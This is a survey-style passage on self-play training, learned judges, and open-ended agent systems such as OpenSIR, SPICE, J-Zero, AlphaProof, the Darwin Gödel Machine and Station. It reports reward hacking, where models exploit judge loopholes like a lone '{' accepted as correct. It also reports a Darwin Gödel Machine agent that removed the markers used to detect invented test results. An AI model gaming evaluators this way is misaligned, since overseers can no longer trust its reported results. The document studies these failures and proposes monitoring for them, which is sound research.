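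OpenSIR rewards the proposer directly for exploring. It begins with one stored problem, "What is 1+1?", and the proposer writes new problems based on stored ones. Part of its reward is the distance between the new problem and the nearest stored one, measured by an embedding model. With this reward, the problems covered 5,914 mathematical concepts, compared with 3,328 without it. The maths score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose by 4.0 points with the reward and 1.3 without it.

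The embedding model compares the problems' text, so some of the reward could come from new wording. The higher scores suggest that much of the variety was real. Human annotators judged 47 of 50 problems valid at the end of training, up from fewer than half at the start. GPT-5 matched only 71% of the labels, which is compatible with the annotators' result because a well-formed problem can still have a wrong label.

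Training the proposer also kept its problems from becoming too hard for the solver. The solve rate averaged 72%, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points. When Kwan and colleagues froze the proposer, the average fell to 65%, the standard deviation rose to 17 points, and almost all of the improvement in mathematics disappeared.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead bases its problems on outside documents. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and uses it to write a question and answer. The solver sees only the question. Given a passage about the solar system, an early proposer asked for the Moon's diameter, which the passage states. A later one invented a planet with a moon the same size as ours but at a different distance, and asked how far away the planet's star must be for a perfect eclipse.

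A target of one half is much less risky here, because the correct answer comes from the document and the solver's mistakes can't change it. SPICE's reward, which peaks at one half, gave an average score of 44.9, compared with 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, which favours harder problems. The proposer can still misread the document, or ask for a fact that nobody could work out without it.

In a separate comparison, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 35.8 and reached 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them, so the documents account for about two-fifths of the 8.1-point gain. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) uses much less outside material, adding a few human-written examples to R-Zero's proposer prompt.

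The published results don't show whether OpenSIR or SPICE is better, because the two methods were tested on different starting models. OpenSIR had the harder test, since it improved models that had already had extensive further training. It raised Qwen3-8B's maths score by 2.4 points, while R-Zero lowered it by 2.7. But OpenSIR's gains eventually level off, and its facts and answers all come from the model. SPICE, which bases its questions on documents, is the better choice when problems depend on facts. The two methods could be combined by rewarding questions that use the documents in new ways.

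### Whether each round must offer more to learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a general explanation for these plateaus. They argue that lasting progress requires the *learnable information* in the generated data to increase from round to round. Their definition considers every model $P$ within a fixed limit on size and computing time, and chooses the one that describes the data $X$ most briefly:

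$$\min_P \left\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is what the model can't predict. The length of the best model is the learnable information, or *epiplexity*. A million zeros and a million coin flips both need only a tiny model, though it predicts the zeros perfectly and can't predict the flips at all. A million moves by strong chess players have much more learnable information than either, because they contain a lot of structure.

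A closed system can learn from problems it generates itself, even though they add no new facts. For example, a proposer can multiply 89 by 97 and ask a solver for the factors of 8,633. Factoring is harder than multiplying, so the solver gets a real exercise with a certain answer. If the numbers are too large, the answer is effectively random to that solver.

Liu and colleagues draw three design rules from this: improvements in the solver should feed back into the proposer and the checker, the model's size or thinking time should grow, and the system should look for new outside material. They measured the information in Absolute Zero's tasks by adding up how much worse a model predicted each piece of training text on first seeing it than after training. Tasks that required writing a program from examples contained the most information. The amount fluctuated sharply over successive rounds of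 self-play rather than rising steadily.

These experiments fit the theory but don't test its main claim, which would require comparing runs in which learnable information rises with runs in which it doesn't. The claim also seems too strong. A student who learns as much this week as last week is still making progress, so each round needs to offer something new but doesn't have to offer more than the round before. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learnable information may be useless for the task and that the measure is new and not yet widely validated.

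Other experiments give the design rules mixed support. In *RemoteZero* (2026), a system for geographical reasoning, accuracy on test data rose from 63.2% to 71.3% over six rounds and was levelling off, but it kept rising when the pool of data grew. Documents also helped SPICE. But R-Diverse improved for five rounds with a fixed model size and no new documents. Outside material may still be necessary in the long run, but repetition can stop a system from improving well before it has used up what its model already contains.

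### Training a judge when there is no exact answer

For tasks such as writing or advice, there is no answer to vote on, so a judge has to score each response. If the judge never changes, the solver may eventually become so good that the judge can't distinguish its better responses from its worse ones. *J-Zero* therefore trains the judge in every round, using pairs of responses in which one is probably better because of how the system produced it:

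- The solver's response should beat the proposer's response to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering.
- A response built from the solver's answers to several smaller tasks should beat the solver's direct response.

For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, training minimises $-\log\sigma(J(y^+) - J(y^-))$, where $J$ is the judge's score and $\sigma$ turns the difference into a probability. The judge's scores don't determine the labels, so training can't simply reinforce the judge's biases.

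The labels can still be wrong. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the labels on 87.9% of the solver-against-proposer pairs, but on only 21.1% of the pairs that favoured the combined response. The judge trained on equal numbers of both, so Opus agreed with only about 55% of its first labels. The combined responses won more than half of their comparisons from the fourth round and 70% to 80% later, while agreement on the solver-against-proposer pairs fell to about 66%. It would make sense to leave out the combined responses until an outside check shows that they are better.

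J-Zero improved for ten rounds. A version with a frozen judge kept pace for about three rounds and then levelled off:

| Qwen3-4B-Base | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Trained judge | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Most of the gain therefore comes without training the judge, but training it adds a lot on open-ended tasks. Training also raised the judge's accuracy from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where it should prefer a plain, correct response to a polished, worse one. The approach still relies on some outside data, because the judge started as an existing reward model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the gains were only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.4 on open-ended ones.

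### Which flaws in a judge training exploits

A judge can grade ordinary answers accurately and still have serious flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a judge that graded a model's normal answers with about 98% accuracy but accepted a lone opening brace, `{`, as correct on 63% of maths problems.

Training can exploit a flaw in the judge only if the model sometimes produces the bad answer and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues define *exposure* as the rate at which the model produces the bad answer, times the rate at which the judge accepts it, times the number of responses in each training step. With 256 responses per step, a trick that the model uses 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick with rates of 0.5% and 90% is rewarded about 1.2 times. The first trick is likely to take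 over sooner, even though the second fools the judge more easily.

In the main experiments, the model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of 36 runs. The first exploit was the trick with the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it was the trick that the judge accepted most often in only six. Exposure predicts only the first exploit, though. In several runs, the first exploit later gave way to a trick that the judge accepted more often, so the check needs to be repeated during training.

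Exploitation happened only on hard problems. In a group of eight attempts, an accepted trick gets a training signal of about +2.5 if it is the only accepted attempt, but about +0.5 if six are accepted. Self-play may therefore encourage exploitation, because the proposer looks for problems that the solver finds hard.

The experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers had planted the tricks in its earlier training data. The original model produced such answers 19 times in 174,760 attempts, and control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often exploitation would occur naturally, though they are strong evidence about which flaw comes first. The judges also compared answers with a reference, which J-Zero's judges do not do.

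### What to log and when to stop

The solver's training reward isn't enough to monitor a run, because it rises when the solver learns a common mistake. These measurements are more useful after each round:

| Measurement | Warning sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Share of labels that a stronger model or a person confirms | It keeps falling | Raise the target solve rate, or take answers from code or documents |
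| Share of problems that are ambiguous or impossible | It rises | Reject them before training, and reward valid problems |
| Share of problems that need the same method as an earlier one | It rises | Compare new problems with every earlier round |
| An early solver's success on new problems, using checked answers | It rises, or falls close to zero | Adjust the proposer's reward, or train the proposer more or less often |
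| Exposure of each known flaw in the judge | It rises | Repair the judge before the next round |
| Score on a fixed outside test | It falls | Return to an earlier model |

Checking 200 problems per round is enough to detect large changes in label accuracy. If 70% of the labels are correct, the standard error is about three percentage points, so a ten-point fall deserves attention, but a two-point fall could be sampling noise.

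J-Zero stopped each run when the model's average score first fell on either group of tasks, and used the last model before the fall. This rule is simple but may stop a run too early. R-Zero's maths score rose by less than a point in both its second and third rounds, and noise could easily hide a gain that small. It is safer to save every model, allow one more round after the first fall, and return to the best saved model if the score doesn't recover. If the labels are also getting worse or repeats are increasing, the extra round probably wastes compute. The test used to choose the model should be separate from the one used to report its final score.

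## Joining problem generation to search and judging open-endedness

Self-play can produce problems that are correct, varied and of the right difficulty, but that nobody needs solved. Evolutionary search finds better answers to a question, but a person has to supply the question. A system that joined the two would invent problems, search for solutions, and use the results to choose the next problems.

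Other people are still the simplest source of worthwhile questions. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran a team of proof-writing agents on about 3,800 open problems taken from papers and solved about 200. Each problem had at least interested the researcher who published it. A system that writes its own questions needs some other sign that they are worth asking.

### Tasks that are neither trivial nor hopeless

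Jürgen Schmidhuber's *POWERPLAY* (2011) describes an early design that searches for a new task together with a change to the solver. It accepts the pair only if the changed solver can do the new task and every earlier one, while the unchanged solver fails the new task. For a solver that can sort at most three numbers, sorting three again would not count, but sorting four would if some change made it possible without losing the ability to sort shorter lists.

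PowerPlay is mainly a theoretical framework, so its chief result is this guarantee rather than a benchmark score. Maintaining the guarantee takes a lot of computation, because accepting 1,000 tasks one at a time requires about 500,000 retests of old tasks even if every proposal succeeds. Useless tasks, such as memorising one more random number, can also easily satisfy it.

Wang, Lehman and Clune (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied a similar idea to simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. Each course has its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) divides the method into three steps:

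1. Every so often, POET alters courses on which the paired agent scores above a minimum. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and prefers unfamiliar ones.
2. It trains each agent on its own course.
3. It tests every agent on every course. If a visiting agent does best, a copy of it replaces the course's own agent.

POET's agents solved many courses that neither direct training nor a curriculum leading straight to the hard course could solve. The third step helps explain why, since a skill learned on one course may be needed on another. But POET's range of courses is limited, so Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, expect it to level off once its agents can cross every terrain it can generate.

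### Asking a model what is interesting

A difficulty test doesn't measure whether a task is useful. OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system by Faldor and colleagues, uses a language model to make that judgement. One model call describes a new task for a robot, and another writes the code for the simulated environment and the reward. The system then compares the task with the most similar ones in its archive, and a model rejects the new task if it adds nothing interesting. Reinforcement learning trains a robot on the tasks that remain. Later prompts include tasks the robot learned and tasks it failed, which helps the model choose what to propose next.

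OMNI-EPIC produced a wider range of tasks than versions without the archive or the interest check. This is good evidence that the check prevents repetition, but weaker evidence that people would value the tasks, because a language model judged whether they were interesting.

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* uses programs instead of a language model's judgment to score how interesting a mathematical object is. A language model evolves these programs, and their scores guide a system that invents concepts and tries to prove statements about them. The evolved programs were better than hand-written ones at leading the system to concepts from elementary number theory. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system*, instead use feedback from attempted proofs and from data to decide which conjectures to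 pursue. Their system recovered the concept of homology from data about polyhedra; homology is roughly a way of counting holes. Both systems rediscovered concepts that mathematicians already value, which is a sensible first test, but the language models' training data probably included those concepts.

### Inventing problems around one theorem

AlphaProof, the Google system that formalised a Kakeya proof, starts from a theorem that somebody wants proved, so it avoids the question of which problems are interesting. If the theorem is hard, a language model writes a very large number of variants of it in Lean, such as special cases, simpler versions and generalisations. AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each variant and trains on the proofs that Lean accepts. It then tries the original theorem again with its updated weights.

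The variants give AlphaProof some successes to learn from even when every attempt at the target problem fails. For an inequality about ten numbers, AlphaProof might first succeed with two numbers, or with all ten equal, and learn a method that also works on the full problem. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It needed up to three days per problem, far longer than the contestants had.

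This joins problem generation to search effectively, but the process ends when the target problem is solved. Two systems from late 2026 let the target change. In the research mode of *PACE* (2026), an agent may switch to proving a different statement if the original request allows it, but the criteria for finishing stay fixed. Without such a restriction, an agent could weaken its theorem after every failure until it became trivial. *Thinking Like a Mathematician* (2026) has agents record why they changed each goal and what the new goal rests on, so that a mathematician can spot this kind of weakening.

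### Programs as problems for other programs

Digital Red Queen, a system from January 2026, uses opponents as its problems. The opponents are programs in Core War, a 1980s game in which programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. In each round, a language model evolves a program to beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Within a round, MAP-Elites maintains variety by grouping programs by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeping the best program in each group.

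Later winners did better against human-written programs that the search had never faced, so their gains weren't limited to beating their own ancestors. However, winners from separate runs also grew more alike in behavior, although their code stayed different. Constantly changing opponents therefore don't prevent this convergence, at least when the rules of the game stay the same.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, from 2025, evolves coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent consists of a frozen language model and the code for its tools and working methods. A parent agent reads logs of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its code to create a child. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on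 Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

A 30-point gain is much too large to come only from luck in picking the best of 80 agents. The improved agents also worked better with other language models, so the changes were not just fixes for one model. But people chose the benchmarks, and the system improved itself only in ways that the benchmarks reward. The system was also open to evaluator gaming. When the developers asked it to stop agents from inventing the results of tests they had never run, one agent removed the markers used to detect invented results.

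### Station

*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) gives agents more freedom. People set a shared goal, but no central program assigns the work. Each agent takes one turn per *tick*, the system's unit of time. Agents run experiments, send messages and submit papers to a common archive, and a separate model reviews the papers. Agents eventually leave, and a successor can inherit an agent's private notes. To prevent premature convergence, new agents can't see the others' work for their first 50 ticks. If the best score stalls for a set period, such as 100 ticks, the system prompts the agents to abandon the leading method and build on a simpler one.

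Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, reports what happened when Station worked on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two other case studies. It produced new results on five open problems:

- a new infinite family of Kakeya sets in finite grids
- new exact arrangements of 604 spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions
- a record for a discrete version of the Kakeya needle problem, which asks how little space a needle needs to turn around
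- a record for the sign uncertainty problem, which concerns functions and their Fourier transforms
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem.

AlphaEvolve's record in 11 dimensions was 593 spheres. Agents on EinsteinArena, the open platform described in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, had already reached 604 by June 2026, so Station contributed new arrangements rather than a higher count. The overlap result complements those of AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover, which had improved only the upper bound. Station's agents also wrote theorems that explain how their constructions work.

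Agents chose their own methods and sub-questions in these projects, but people chose the 14 problems. Chung and Du also tried a version without a research goal. The agents developed a division of labour and a shared culture, then began to interpret quirks of the software as evidence of consciousness. Their freedom clearly produced novelty, but nothing checked whether their conclusions were true.

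### Research questions without a score

A more useful test gives agents a research question but no score. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took the main questions from three machine-learning papers, withheld the findings and turned off web access. They divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts and had GPT-5.5 check how many appeared, with evidence, in the agents' reports. They ran each system three times per question:

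| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a puzzle-solving agent form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do language models' outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do recurrent networks store information about time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |

(The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover three different language models.)

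For this test, Station had a supervisor that held agents to their chosen direction for a fixed period, and a prompt every 50 ticks that asked them to reconsider whether human researchers would care about their work. Removing both lowered the score on the first question from 75.8% to 57.9%. That is still far above the other systems, so most of Station's lead there came from something else. Token use may have contributed, because Du and Chung equalised the time for experiments but not the number of tokens. The models may also have trained on the first paper, which appeared in 2025. But the other systems used some of the same models and recovered little, so memory of the paper alone can't explain the lead.

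Agents were much worse at choosing questions. An author of the first paper rated 24 of the agents' proposals that went beyond its findings and gave 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they dwelt on minor details. Du and Chung describe a *streetlight effect*, in which agents prefer questions that are easy to investigate. On the third question, agents often tried to improve the networks' memory, which gave them a metric to raise, although the paper's aim was to explain how the memory works.

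Two further projects had no paper to match. In one, agents found that a hidden preference passes from one language model to another most strongly when the second model's trainable add-on is medium-sized. Researchers reported the same pattern in a paper released after the agents' training data ended. The agents also restored the effect with a large add-on by training only the early layers, a method Du and Chung believe is new. These are real findings, but each project had only one run, and people searched the reports for the promising results.

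### A definition of open-endedness

Researchers use "open-ended" loosely. Qu and colleagues apply it to CORAL's tasks, which have fixed scores, while Du and Chung apply it only to tasks without a fixed score. Hughes and colleagues define it as a property of a system's output relative to an observer, who sees a sequence of *artifacts*, such as programs or theorems, and learns to predict later ones. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts.

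The output is *novel* if there is always a less predictable artifact still to come:

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is *learnable* if seeing more artifacts always improves the prediction of a later one:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both. These invented errors fit the definition so far:

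| Artifacts seen | Error on artifact 20 | Error on artifact 30 | Error on artifact 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| First 15 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| First 19 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Novelty means that the errors increase along each row, and learnability means that they decrease down each column. A television showing random noise lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the distribution, every frame is equally unpredictable. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels lacks learnability, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

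Whether a system counts as open-ended depends heavily on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could not learn from it, and a far more knowledgeable alien would not find its designs novel. They also allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, stopped showing much novelty after about a month.

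The learnability condition is too strict for real systems if read literally, because a single artifact from which the observer learns nothing would violate it. It makes more sense to check whether the observer generally learns from the artifacts.

### AlphaEvolve, Absolute Zero and Station

Nobody seems to have fitted such a predictor to the logs of these three systems, so any judgment of their open-endedness has to rely on indirect evidence. The observer here is a human expert.

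AlphaEvolve meets both conditions for part of a run. Its early programs can surprise an expert, and each one builds on earlier programs that the expert can read, although some evolved code is obscure. Novelty fades as the score levels off and the edits become adjustments of constants. On the 26-circle problem, the remaining gains are mostly in late decimal places. AlphaEvolve is therefore usually open-ended only within one problem. Combined with mathematicians who keep giving it new problems, it stays open-ended much longer, but the mathematicians then supply part of the open-endedness.

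Absolute Zero's short programs are learnable, but their novelty is much less certain, because an expert programmer might soon find them predictable. The case is stronger if the observer is the solver, because the reward favours problems that it can solve only some of the time. The definition of open-endedness allows the tasks' learnable information to fluctuate, as Liu, Qi and colleagues found it did, provided it keeps reaching new highs, but their measurements don't establish that it does. The evidence covers a single training process, and how the system would behave over a longer period is unknown.

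Of the three, Station has the best claim to being open-ended. Its mathematical results were new to specialists, and the accompanying theorems make them easier to learn from. In a 2025 project on combining biological datasets, an idea from tick 353 led to a new best method 13 ticks later, and its code was still part of the best method at tick 1,467. This suggests a horizon of more than 1,000 ticks within one assigned goal. The low ratings of the agents' proposals and the strange beliefs in the version without a goal are reasons to doubt that Station is open-ended beyond an assigned goal.

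### Measuring open-endedness

The most direct measure of open-endedness is the number of new kinds of solution over time. *Enhanced POET* (2020) introduced a count of courses that were neither too easy nor too hard when POET created them and that an agent later solved. The count levelled off with the original, limited set of obstacles but kept rising with a richer way of generating terrain. Such a measure should define "new" by method or behaviour, because comparing wording would count R-Zero's chicken and motorcycle problems as different. Whether the count is flattening also matters more than how high it is.

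A second measure is how often later results use earlier ones. A system that produces endless new artifacts without building on any of them is only sampling. Family trees and citations in Station's archive make reuse easy to count, but the counts can overstate its importance, since an agent may cite a paper it didn't need. A better test would restart the search from an earlier point with one result deleted. If the later discovery appears just as soon, the deleted result was not a stepping stone to it.

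Testing a system on outside tasks, as Digital Red Queen does with human-written programs it has not seen, helps show whether the system succeeds only by its own measures. But any fixed outside test eventually becomes too easy, and a strong score may reflect reliability more than discovery. Comparing a system's findings with papers published after its models' training data ends avoids both problems and also tests whether researchers care about the questions. A fair comparison should include every finding, because people who search a long report for matches will usually find some.

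### Whether a fixed evaluator limits discovery

According to one argument, evolutionary search can never be open-ended while its evaluator stays the same. The evaluator defines success, so the search has nothing left to gain once it reaches the highest possible score. A fixed evaluator also excludes ideas it can't score, such as the eight-term functions that improved the uncertainty inequality after people changed the evaluator.

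The reply is that one rich domain can supply novelty for a very long time. Go's rules stayed the same, but AlphaGo kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Kissing numbers are an even better example, because the same simple check works in every dimension and mathematicians know the exact answer in only a few. In *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a team of agents to improve the lower bounds in 19 dimensions between 25 and 55. The agents also found new ways of representing the problem.

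Each side is right about a different kind of evaluator. A score for packing 26 circles defines a single problem, and a system can learn only so much from it. A checker for kissing arrangements or Lean proofs defines only what counts as valid, so it can be used on an unlimited number of problems. Having many problems isn't enough, as AdA's plateau among 25 billion tasks shows. The problems also have to differ in ways that require new ideas.

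A fixed checker also provides no way to choose among valid results, and Hughes and colleagues warn that a system working across all of mathematics could spend its effort on obscure theorems. For now, people are much better than agents at making that choice. To measure how much it matters, researchers could run many copies of one system with the same proof checker and let mathematicians redirect half of them whenever progress stalls. Other mathematicians would then rate the theorems without knowing which half they came from.
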